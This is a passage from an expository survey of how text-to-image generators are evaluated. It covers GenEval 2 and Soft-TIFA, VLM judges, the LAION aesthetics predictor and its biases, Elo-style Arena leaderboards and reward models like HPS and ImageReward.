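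GenEval 2 replaces the detector with Soft-TIFA, using Qwen3-VL as the VLM. Kamath and colleagues measured its agreement with people by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50 per cent is guesswork and 100 per cent is perfect. Soft-TIFA reached 94.5 per cent with a geometric mean and 93.0 with an arithmetic mean, compared with 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. The geometric mean's lead over VQAScore was much larger on images made with rewritten prompts (94.4 against 90.5) than on images made with the original prompts (94.2 against 93.5). With GPT-4o as the VLM, VQAScore was slightly ahead.

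A high AUROC means that the scores rank images in roughly the right order, but not that they can be read as percentages. Gemini had a geometric-mean score of 44.6, although people judged that its images fully matched only 31.0 per cent of the prompts. Soft-TIFA is particularly weak on verbs. For the four newest generators, it gave verb atoms an average score of 31.4, while people accepted 65 per cent of them.

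AUROC also detects drift better than the gap in average scores does, since it doesn't depend on how many of the images are correct. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three generations of Qwen's VLMs, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With each one, VQAScore agreed well with people about generators older than the VLM and less well about newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that short questions about single atoms are less sensitive to the look of a picture, but they expect that Soft-TIFA could drift too, given enough time. Some of the fall in agreement may also be due to better generators making subtler mistakes, which would lower AUROC even if the style of the pictures had stayed the same.

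### How far GenEval 2 has been solved

Scores on the new benchmark have risen fast. With a single attempt at each prompt, Google's Nano Banana 2 gets a geometric-mean score of 63.4, compared with 44.6 for the original Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). Systems that check their own pictures and try again score higher still. In *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model checks each image and rewrites the prompt for up to five rounds, which raised a version of Qwen-Image from 29.0 to 70.4. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) turns each prompt into a fixed list of conditions, then edits or redraws the picture depending on which condition failed. This raised the small generator FLUX.2-Klein from 34.2 to 71.5. By October 2026, the system in *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which can return to any earlier picture and edit it again, had reached 84.3.

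The benchmark is well on the way to being solved on the automatic score, less than a year after its release. The top score of 84.3 doesn't mean that 84 per cent of the prompts are now entirely right, because Soft-TIFA's geometric mean was well above the human figure for every generator in the original study. The system with that score was also trained on a reward that includes a Soft-TIFA geometric mean, and it submits whichever of its pictures has the highest such mean. Some of its success may come from finding pictures that suit this kind of judge.

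Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, measured how much selection alone can raise the score. They drew five images per prompt with the generator Z-Image-Turbo and kept the one that GenEval 2's own judge scored highest, which raised the score from 30.4 to 48.7. Part of that increase is real, since the best of five attempts is often better than a single one, and part comes from scoring errors that happen to favor the chosen image. But the system in *GEMS* scored 63.5 with the same generator, about 15 points more than any method of choosing among five such images could. Its checker, Kimi K2.5, comes from a different company than the benchmark's judge, Qwen3-VL, so the extra points are unlikely to come only from exploiting that judge's errors.

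Published comparisons also need care, because they may mix scores from people with scores from an automatic judge. In the results table by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, Nano Banana 2 scores 56.1 on verbs and its predecessor 86.7. The older model's scores for all five skills are identical to those people gave it in the study by Kamath and colleagues. The newer model's scores presumably come from the automatic judge, which is much stricter about verbs.

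### Different winners for different prompts

GenEval 2 covers a narrow range of templated prompts. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 12 measures across eight categories of prompt, using 2,400 images that people had already rated. No measure had the highest rank correlation with those ratings in every category.

| Category | Best measure | Its correlation | CLIPScore |
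|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Left, right, above, below | VQAScore | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Depth | DSG | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Other relations | HPS | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Counts | TIFA | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.64 | 0.28 |

DA Score uses a VLM's answers to questions about each object and its attributes. HPS and ImageReward were trained on people's choices between images. ImageReward beat every question-based measure on shape and texture, which is a little surprising because it was not built to check facts. One possible reason is that question-based scores often cluster near 1, so they barely separate a good image from a slightly better one. Measures that don't use the prompt had correlations near zero in almost every case.

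Some of these wins are too narrow to mean much. On depth, DSG scores 0.427 and HPS scores 0.416. If the images are split evenly, each category has only about 300, so chance could easily reverse that order. The winners may also be out of date, because all the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and methods of the same period. The study is still good evidence against trusting a single measure for every kind of prompt.

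Human ratings also vary with how they are collected. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100,000 ratings of images from four generators, using four templates. Depending on the template, people gave a score on a scale, marked individual words of the prompt, answered questions about parts of the prompt or chose between two images. The template and the set of prompts could change which generator or measure ranked higher.

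Measured agreement also depends on the exact instructions given to raters. In the GenEval audit, Kamath and colleagues told raters to accept "above" if it held either in the three-dimensional scene or in the flat picture. GenEval's program compares only the boxes in the flat picture, so it will fail some images that these raters passed. A stricter rule for raters would have made the program appear more accurate.

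### Vision-language models as judges

By 2026, most new benchmarks used a large VLM as the judge. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the most thorough checks of such a judge. The benchmark has 600 prompts in English and Chinese, each in a short and a long form, and Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether an image meets each of the specific requirements its prompt tests. To test Gemini, five people independently judged 1,200 of these requirements on images from ten generators. Gemini agreed with the majority 86 per cent of the time, while a single person agreed with the majority of the other four 94.8 per cent of the time.

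Gemini's 86 per cent agreement with people is only about three points higher than a program would get by marking every requirement as satisfied, because people judged about 83 per cent of them to be satisfied. Gemini rejected 95 of the roughly 992 requirements that people accepted, or about 10 per cent. It accepted 73 of the roughly 208 that people rejected, so it missed 35 per cent of the errors that people saw. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a common choice for researchers who want a judge they can run themselves, agreed with people only 76 per cent of the time, which is worse than marking everything as satisfied.

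Yet the rankings were almost right. Gemini's ranking of the ten generators had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking, and even Qwen's reached 0.90. Mistakes on single images largely cancel when the judge makes them at similar rates for every generator, and these ten were far apart, with human scores from 60.8 to 94.2. Small differences between generators are less reliable. If Gemini's two error rates held for every generator, it would measure a true improvement of 2 points as about 1.1. Gemini's largest ranking error was for FLUX.2 [dev], which it put sixth and people put fourth. It scored that model 5 points too low, while most of the others were within 2. That might be a milder case of what happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on GenEval, although 5 points here is only six requirements out of 120.

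Gemini agreed with people least often on logical reasoning (80 per cent of the time) and most often on style (90 per cent). People disagreed with one another in much the same categories where Gemini disagreed with them. Some of the disagreement on such prompts comes from the question itself, and a better judge can't do much to reduce that part.

VLMs get many questions wrong even when the answer is clear. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 very hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and another for a compass needle that points at the setting sun. When asked 117 hard questions of this kind directly, the VLM agreed with people on 68.4 per cent. Hu, Bell and Zheng then made it locate its evidence first. It draws a box around each die, or a line along the needle, checks whether the marks are in the right place, and tries again if they aren't. An ordinary program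 then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. Agreement on the same questions rose to 91.5 per cent.

The extra accuracy takes an average of 59.5 VLM calls per image. The program also drops a task from the generator's average if the VLM can't place its marks correctly on the image after several attempts. This happens more often with weak generators, whose pictures tend to be harder to mark up, and the failure rate has a correlation of −0.92 with the final score. Some dropped images are fine but crowded. If most are bad, however, dropping them makes weak generators look better than they should.

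Hu, Bell and Zheng also replaced the VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two OpenAI models. Each pair of judges agreed on at least 96.7 per cent of 365 questions, slightly more than the 95.3 per cent agreement between the method and people on those questions. The agreement between judges shows that the result doesn't depend on one VLM, but it can't replace a comparison with people because the judges can make the same mistakes.

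### Whether better judges solve the problem

Drift may be only a temporary problem, because VLMs keep improving and researchers can rescore old images whenever a better one appears. Checking a picture is also often easier than making it, and a judge only has to be reliable on the questions it is asked. For example, once a program has found the dice in an image, adding them up is trivial, while Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator Hu, Bell and Zheng tested, met every requirement on only 23.9 per cent of scored tasks.

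Those questions have to get harder, because requirements that every generator satisfies can't be used to compare them. On UniGenBench++, the ten strongest generators satisfied 46 per cent of the requirements every time. Researchers then have to write prompts that generators still get wrong, and whether an image matches such a prompt tends to be hard to judge as well. Newer VLMs are not necessarily much better at judging this. On the 1,200 requirements that people checked, GPT-5.6 agreed with them 87 per cent of the time, only one percentage point more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it still accepted about a third of what people rejected.

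*GenOlympiad* suggests that bringing automatic judges closer to people often takes a better judging procedure, not just a better model. A better procedure works for counts, angles and positions, where the judge can point to evidence in the image. It helps less with questions like whether one animal is playing with another or chasing it, where the judge has no such evidence to point to.

Using a judge from a different model family than the generator, or than the VLM that helped train it, removes another source of error. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses a VLM in training that belongs to the same Qwen family as GenEval 2's official judge, so it also reports results from a second judge outside that family.

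Only new human judgments can reveal drift while it is happening, but fewer are needed than the GenEval audit used. Wang, Li and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,200 requirements and found that 600 to 800 ranked the ten generators in nearly the same order as the full set, with an average correlation of 0.90 to 0.93. The correlation is slightly inflated because the full set includes the sample. With five people per requirement, a sample of that size takes 3,000 to 4,000 judgments, about a sixth of what Kamath and colleagues collected.

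## Aesthetic quality and the attempt to score it

Aesthetic quality is how good an image looks to a viewer, regardless of how well it matches its prompt. It differs from realism and from technical quality, which means sharpness and the absence of defects such as noise or a sixth finger. A passport photograph is real, sharp and free of defects, but few people would find it beautiful.

Some developers now score these properties separately when they choose training images. In *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a VLM gives each image one score for aesthetics (composition, colour and lighting, and artistic expression) and another for image quality (sharpness, artifacts and anatomical errors). *BluePixel* (2026), which presents an image editor, makes a similar distinction.

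The two can move in opposite directions. Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemist*, trained five versions of Stable Diffusion a little further on 3,350 carefully chosen images, and three experts compared the results with the originals. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the new version had a win rate of 62 per cent on aesthetic quality but only 41 per cent on freedom from defects. (They call the second property "fidelity", which gives that word yet another meaning.)

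Viewers don't always judge the quality or fidelity of an image separately from the attractiveness of the person in it. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed AI had made all the faces, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only fidelity or quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

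### How the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor works

The best-known attempt to score aesthetic quality comes from LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021 to make open datasets. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small network that predicts how much people would like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its only input is the features that CLIP extracts from the image.

CLIP turns the image into 768 features, and the program scales them so that the whole list has length 1. The list then passes through five layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Most networks put a nonlinear step between layers, but IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a third-party version of the predictor, shows those steps switched off. Weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums. If one layer outputs $2v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$, and the next adds three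 times the first to the second, the result is $7v_1+2v_2$. The five layers therefore reduce to

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{768} w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ are the features and the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every image. A feature that responded to blur would lower the score of a racing car as much as that of a passport photograph, unless CLIP happened to have another feature for blur that suggests speed.

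Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between the score and the human rating, so the score estimates an average opinion.

Schuhmann applied the predictor to the 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B, a collection of links to pictures on the web, and published the subsets above several thresholds:

| Minimum score | Images left | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
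| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the images that scored 5 or more. Researchers often use the 6.5 subset for further training, and some also use the predictor to judge generated images. Newer projects have replaced the predictor but kept the method. *Intern Lumina U2* removes images with bad text or poor captions, then keeps the top 70 per cent of the rest by aesthetic score. *WeLM-Image* (November 2026) describes a private scorer, trained on pairwise comparisons, that rates a pool of 600 million images.

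### Where the ratings came from

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings through code, documentation and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains the work. They came from three collections:

| Collection | Images | Raters | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of a photography contest website | 201 |
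| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 volunteers | 1 |

For the 40 per cent of images that come from the last two collections, the average score is usually a single person's rating. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active people gave 87.4 per cent of the ratings. According to the dataset's documentation, the raters are mostly western and their taste will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

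AVA's many ratings come from members of the contest site, who voted on how good a photograph was for a set theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs in contests with unhappy themes, such as fear, tended to get lower marks. The predictor treats all these votes as if people had been asked how much they liked the picture.

Schuhmann's own taste also influenced the result. Other networks predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he chose the linear one because its top-ranked images looked best to him, and he weighted the three collections by eye. He presented the predictor as unfinished and asked for volunteers to improve it. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

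### What passes at 6.5

Taylor and colleagues then examined what the predictor favours. They compared captions across the 1.2 billion images that score at least 4.5, and ran the predictor on 249,351 artworks from New York's Metropolitan Museum and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern western painting.

Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. One of Picasso's 762 works reached that score, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings passed. Only 177 works in the museum's collection passed, and 60 of these were Japanese woodblock prints. No Egyptian or Islamic items passed, nor did any of the 30,011 Greek and Roman ones.

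Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, meaning that the predictor's scores reflect western taste. The museum scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. Greek and Roman art is central to the western tradition, yet it had the lowest median score of any department, and only one of 37,709 items of European sculpture and decorative art passed. Much of the gap in scores probably comes from comparing flat pictures with photographs of pots, armour and statues, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge as a partial explanation. But the medium can't explain Picasso's scores, because Cortès was also a painter.

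They suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. That fits the results for the abstract paintings, but not for the woodblock prints. It also doesn't explain why Impressionist paintings passed almost as often as Realist ones (4.9 per cent against 5.9). The results fit better with a predictor that gives higher scores to recognisable, conventionally attractive views, whether or not they look like photographs.

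### Captions that mention women, men and religions

For the captions, Taylor and colleagues measured whether a word was more common above the 6.5 threshold than in the dataset as a whole:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{score} \ge 6.5)}{P(\text{word})}$$

A value of 0 means the word is equally common in both, and a negative value means it is rarer above the threshold. Captions that mention women were more likely than average to pass, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than average, and captions that mention Jews or Muslims passed less often.

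Taylor and colleagues caution that PMI is a relative measure, so it doesn't show how many images a term appears with. The terms for "white" and "Latino" have the same PMI of −0.95, but the first appears in the captions of 9,617 high-scoring images and the second in only 26. (The first term presumably also matches white dresses and white horses.) Taylor and colleagues also note that captions leave out what their writers take for granted. People seldom describe someone as European or Caucasian, so a low figure for those words doesn't show that the predictor gives such people low scores.

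The comparison also doesn't control for the kind of picture. If captions with "woman" more often belong to studio portraits, and captions with "man" to product photographs, the predictor could create the gap without responding to gender. The filtered dataset would be just as unbalanced, but the remedy would be different.

### Changing one thing in a photograph

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tried to separate such causes by altering single images. The August 2026 study lightened or darkened the skin in small steps in 210 real photographs of faces and 54 faces generated by SDXL, leaving everything else unchanged. Xu then ran the LAION predictor and three other scorers on all the images.

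On the generated faces, the LAION score rose as the skin became darker. Picking the highest-scoring of four versions selected a skin tone about one level darker on a six-level scale. On the real faces, the score was instead highest near the unaltered photograph and fell slightly, by about 0.07 points, whether the skin became lighter or darker.

As a check, Xu made the same change to everything except the skin. The score fell by about as much, so the penalty wasn't specific to skin. Blurring the whole photograph lowered the score about six times as much. Xu concludes that the predictor's scores favor "fidelity", here meaning closeness to the original photograph, and that its apparent preference for darker skin came from the way SDXL generates faces.

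This is good evidence against a simple preference for one skin tone, and a reason to be cautious about audits that use only generated images. But the study compares each photograph only with altered copies of itself, so a predictor that gave every photograph of one group a lower score could still produce this pattern. Xu also changed only lightness, not hair or facial features, and says the study neither supports nor contradicts the caption findings. The same experiment on body shape failed because stretching a torso distorts the picture, which itself lowers the score.

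### A benchmark with professional raters

Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) includes a benchmark, ERIA-1K, that tests how well the predictor agrees with people who know about pictures. Of its 1,000 images, about half are photographs and a quarter are illustrations or anime. Most of the rest are posters and other web images. The raters had backgrounds in fine art, design or photography, and first had to pass a test of aesthetic judgment.

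The raters compared images in pairs, because people who give marks out of ten tend to shift their standards during a session. Baidu's team arranged the comparisons like a Swiss-system chess tournament, pairing images with similar records in each round so that few comparisons were wasted on obvious mismatches. This gave every image a level from 1 to 10.

The LAION predictor's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with these levels. Two newer scorers, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, reached 0.43 and 0.45, and Baidu's scorer reached 0.74. Baidu's scorer was trained on ratings that the same team collected, so its higher correlation may partly reflect that team's taste.

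Baidu's team also found that the LAION predictor scores anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated images too highly, which makes it doubtful as a measure of photorealism. This may be because a third of its training images were AI-generated and rated by enthusiasts.

### One number for everyone

A single score can be useful because people's tastes overlap. Baidu's scorer could not have reached 0.74 on unseen images unless the raters' tastes had a good deal in common. In the study by Startsev and colleagues, experts preferred the look of the further-trained model for all five versions of Stable Diffusion, with win rates between 57 and 69 per cent. Even the LAION predictor picks up some of this shared taste. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes samples from ten score bands, in which the low-scoring pictures were colourless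 or full of text and the high-scoring ones looked professional.

The same study by Startsev and colleagues is also evidence that choosing training images for their looks improves a generator. They started from about 10 billion web images and removed those with obvious faults or low aesthetic appeal. To make the final selection, they scored a sample of 1,000 images by hand, found which of a diffusion model's internal responses to words such as "artistic" and "complex" best separated the good images from the worse ones, and used those responses to choose. Training on the selected images hardly changed how faithfully the generator followed prompts.

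That supports careful selection more than it supports the LAION score. For comparison, Startsev and colleagues trained the same models on 3,350 images that scored at least 6.5 on the LAION predictor, and the experts preferred the look of the team's own versions, with win rates of 56 to 60 per cent. The team also had to limit its filter for technical quality to keep it from favouring narrow subjects such as architecture and interiors. Other filters can do more damage. In *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), an extra filter with limits on brightness, shape and a "natural score" made the generator worse overall and cut its score for drawing text from 0.52 to 0.12.

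The main objection to averaging ratings is that it hides differences of taste, which more data will not remove. Suppose everyone gives picture A a 6, while 60 per cent give picture B a 9 and the rest give it a 1. B's average is $0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 1 = 5.8$. A filter with a threshold of 6 keeps A and discards B, although most people like B better. A picture that half of all viewers rate 10 and the other half rate 1 averages 5.5, so it fails at a threshold of 6 or 6.5.

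*AVA: A Large-Scale Database for Aesthetic Visual Analysis* reports that the photographs with the most disagreement among voters tended to be unconventional. The published dataset includes the full spread of votes, but the LAION predictor learned only from the averages. A filter built on that predictor will therefore tend to remove experimental work even if many people love it.

Taste also changes. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a set of training images, notes that people used to prefer highly stylised generated pictures and now prefer natural, photograph-like ones. A predictor trained on ratings from 2022 will keep giving the older look high scores.

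Taylor and colleagues would replace the single score with descriptive labels, so that a developer would say "we selected for photorealism" instead of "we selected for quality". That would be more honest, but developers would still have to decide what to select, since anyone choosing a few thousand images from 10 billion needs some ranking. The labels would let users see whose ranking it was and pick a generator that suited them.

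### Hume's judges

The philosopher David Hume offered another answer in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He accepted that beauty is a feeling in the viewer and that a feeling can't be false, but he thought it absurd to rank a minor poet as Milton's equal. He proposed that the shared verdict of good judges should be the standard. A good judge has sound sense, notices fine details, has long practice, has compared many works and is free of prejudice.

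On this view, the LAION predictor learned from the wrong people. The contest photographers had practice and had compared many works, but mostly in one medium. The 18 volunteers who rated logos probably had neither qualification. Baidu's raters come much closer to qualifying. *Fine-T2I* similarly relies on the taste of professional photographers for its real images.

It is hard to identify good judges of images without first assuming which images are good. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects leather and the other iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Judgments of technical quality can be checked against similar evidence, such as the number of fingers on a hand. There is often no such evidence for composition or colour, so a test of aesthetic judgment can only check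 whether candidates agree with the people who wrote the test.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that raters for HPSv3, a later version of the HPS scorer, had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and that the scorer was trained only on pairs on which the raters were almost unanimous. The remaining raters agree very well partly because this selection removed disagreement.

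Hume's second test is whether a work still pleases people centuries later and in other countries. Nobody can apply it to a newly generated picture, but it counts against the LAION predictor, which scores Cortès far above Picasso and Dalí.

Hume also thought that some disagreements among judges, such as those between the young and the old or between people from countries with different customs, were blameless and would never disappear. Baidu's team encountered something similar with screened professionals. When several of them worked on the same tournament, their conflicting standards made the rankings inconsistent, so each rater had to complete a separate tournament. Even a follower of Hume would therefore need several scores, or one score with a statement of whose taste it represents.

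### Asking for an ugly picture

Suppose someone types "an ugly, out-of-focus snapshot of a birthday cake, with harsh flash and clashing colours", perhaps for a joke or an album cover. One generator returns exactly that, while another returns a crisp, softly lit photo of a cake that could be in a magazine.

The LAION predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so it will almost certainly give the magazine cake a higher score. Its defenders can reply that this ranking is correct, because the first picture is ugly and aesthetic quality doesn't depend on the prompt. They can argue that a separate measure should check whether the user wanted an ugly picture, and that the mistake is to treat an aesthetic score as a measure of overall quality.

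Scorers that do receive the prompt can't use that defence, and Guo and colleagues tested several of them. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two or more features that people usually mark down, such as bad lighting or a gloomy mood. They generated an image from each version of the caption, and a VLM decided which image fitted the rewritten prompt better. Its decisions agreed closely with people's. Each scorer then had to pick the better image for the rewritten prompt:

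| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1 |
| CLIP | No | 91.3 |

The ugly image was the correct answer in most pairs, so CLIP's high score may be partly luck. HPSv3's score is harder to excuse because it was worse than random guessing. CLIP usually matched the image to the prompt, so the low scores probably come from the preference training rather than from difficult prompts.

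Guo and colleagues also used 2,928 photographs from AVA whose blur, grain or odd exposure appeared deliberate. For each one, a generator made a clean picture from a description that left out the style. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture against a prompt that asked for the style. The clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

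One objection is that these prompts ask for technical faults, and that a generator should please most people by default. Guo and colleagues answer that only lack of clarity might count as a fault, while mood, brightness and realism are artistic choices. Even blur, they add, can convey movement or feeling. They accept a pleasing default but object when it overrides an explicit request.

Some good pictures are also ugly, which weakens the defence of scores that ignore the prompt. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI images commonly score between 10 and 15. Hume wrote that a judge should consider what a work is for and how well it achieves that purpose, and by that standard a painting of terror can succeed by being hard to look at.

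The bias can carry over to generators that developers adjust to raise such scores. Mannering and colleagues prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The faces' predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues tested DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 [dev] trained partly on HPSv2.1. About 64 per cent of the time, its image from the ugly prompt fitted that prompt no better than its image from the ordinary one did.

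An image generator can make ugly images on request and still make attractive ones from ordinary prompts. On the ordinary prompts, images from Google's Nano Banana averaged about 12 on HPSv3, close to DanceFlux's average of about 14. On the prompts for ugly images, Nano Banana's average fell by 9.4 points and DanceFlux's by only 1.1.

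## Human preference as the definition of quality

A scorer that never sees the prompt can't account for someone wanting an ugly cake, but the person who typed the prompt would probably pick the badly lit snapshot over the magazine photo. This suggests a simpler definition of quality, in which the better of two images made for the same prompt is the one people choose. The better generator is the one whose images they choose more often.

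Defining quality as human preference lets each voter decide how much a missing bicycle matters compared with a lurid sky, so it doesn't require reference photographs or a list of prompt details to check. But it assumes that a vote measures one thing, that voters largely agree, and that their choices don't depend on how the question is asked. A ranking built from the votes also assumes that they form a consistent order.

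### From votes to ratings

Raw win rates are hard to compare, since a generator that meets weak opponents wins more often. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each generator $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Leaderboards put the strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, by setting $R_i = 400\log_{10}s_i$. The probability becomes

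$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

With a gap of 70 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.175} = 0.67$, so the stronger generator wins $1/1.67$, or 60 per cent, of comparisons. With a gap of 400 points, it wins 91 per cent.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, describe the usual way to find the ratings. If $W_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, with a tie counting as half a win for each, the program picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable:

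$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{i\neq j} W_{ij}\,\ln P(i \succ j)$$

The model can compare two generators even if their images were never judged against each other. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 2. If B beats C equally often, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C 69 per cent of the time.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every generator's rating leaves every prediction the same. Arena (2026) overlooked this when it described Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open model in the Art category of its text-to-image leaderboard, as having 86 per cent of the top score. The gap was about 200 points, which means voters would choose the open model's picture over the top model's only about a quarter of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise the 86 per cent to 92 without changing how often voters would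 be expected to choose it.

### The Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where people compare the outputs of two unnamed models and vote for one. Its text-to-image board is among the most cited rankings of image generators. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* announced a new generator by citing its rank there and its 79-point gain over the previous version. Under Arena's rating formula, that gain means voters would prefer the new version's picture to the old version's 61 per cent of the time.

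Arena's (2026) overall leaderboard of 3 June 2026 drew on 5.4 million votes for 66 models. An OpenAI model led with a score of 1384 ± 6, followed by one from Reve at 1280 ± 11 and one from Google at 1269 ± 4. The gap between the OpenAI and Reve models corresponds to a win rate of about 65 per cent for OpenAI's. The Reve and Google models were too close to separate, and the leaderboard gave each a possible rank of second or third. The seven models from 18th to 24th place were within 7 points of one another, and a 7-point gap predicts a win rate of 51 per cent for the higher-scoring model.

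Newer OpenAI models have since taken the lead. On 29 November, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led the Art category with 1,422, followed by GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst with 1,418, a gap so small that each would be expected to win about half of their direct comparisons. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was ninth in that category with 1,307. It entered the overall board in 11th place with 1,296, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary in Chinese that counts gaps within the margin of error as ties.

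The margins cover only sampling error in the votes. More votes shrink them, but they don't account for how the scores might change with different voters or prompts. On Artificial Analysis' rival *Text to Image Leaderboard*, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scores 1195 ± 9 and the related model Flare scores 1189 ± 9, so either could be first. In Arena's Art category, Sunburst leads Flare by 31 points. Both results can be right, because Artificial Analysis runs both models at their maximum setting and its prompts aren't limited to art.

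### Reward models

Votes are slow and cost money, so researchers often use reward models instead. A reward model takes a prompt $c$ and an image $x$ and returns a score $r(c,x)$. Each training example is a pair in which people preferred $x_w$ to $x_l$, and the usual loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen image scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 when the chosen image scores 2 points lower. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a strength for each image instead of each generator.

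*ImageReward* (2023) paid trained annotators to compare images generated from prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected preferences through a free web app where anyone could write prompts, generate images and pick the one they preferred. Its scoring model, PickScore, was trained to give similar scores to images that users called a tie. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), the source of HPSv2, hired 57 people to rank images from several generators alongside real photographs. *HPSv3* (2025) replaced HPSv2's CLIP-style network with a vision-language model that gives each image a range of possible scores, so doubtful votes have less influence on training.

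| Reward model | Comparisons | Voters | Accuracy on held-out votes (%) | Accuracy of a person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 | Paid annotators | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | Over 500,000 | Web app users | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | Paid annotators | 83.3 | 78.1 |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Screened annotators | 76.9 | – |

Each row uses different test votes, so the accuracies can't be compared between rows. On ImageReward's test pairs, HPSv2 got only 65.7 per cent right.

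Two of the models predict people's choices better than another person does. This doesn't require superhuman taste, because a model can learn the majority's preferences while a person answers with their own. The best possible accuracy depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs of images. In ImageReward's data, two annotators agree on 65.3 per cent of pairs. If they always agree on some pairs and guess on the rest, no model can do better than 65.3 per cent. If every pair is equally contentious, each annotator sides with the majority about 78 per cent of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right that often. ImageReward may therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

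High accuracy on old votes also doesn't guarantee much on new images. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, had experts compare two images for each of 2,000 prompts, drawn from 16 recent generators or versions of them, and choose the one that looked better. They then gave the same pairs to three of the reward models and to their own judge, which uses a VLM:

| Scorer | Agreement with experts on pairs (%) | Rank correlation across generators |
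|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 52 | 0.05 |
| HPSv2 | 53 | 0.24 |
| HPSv3 | 57 | 0.24 |
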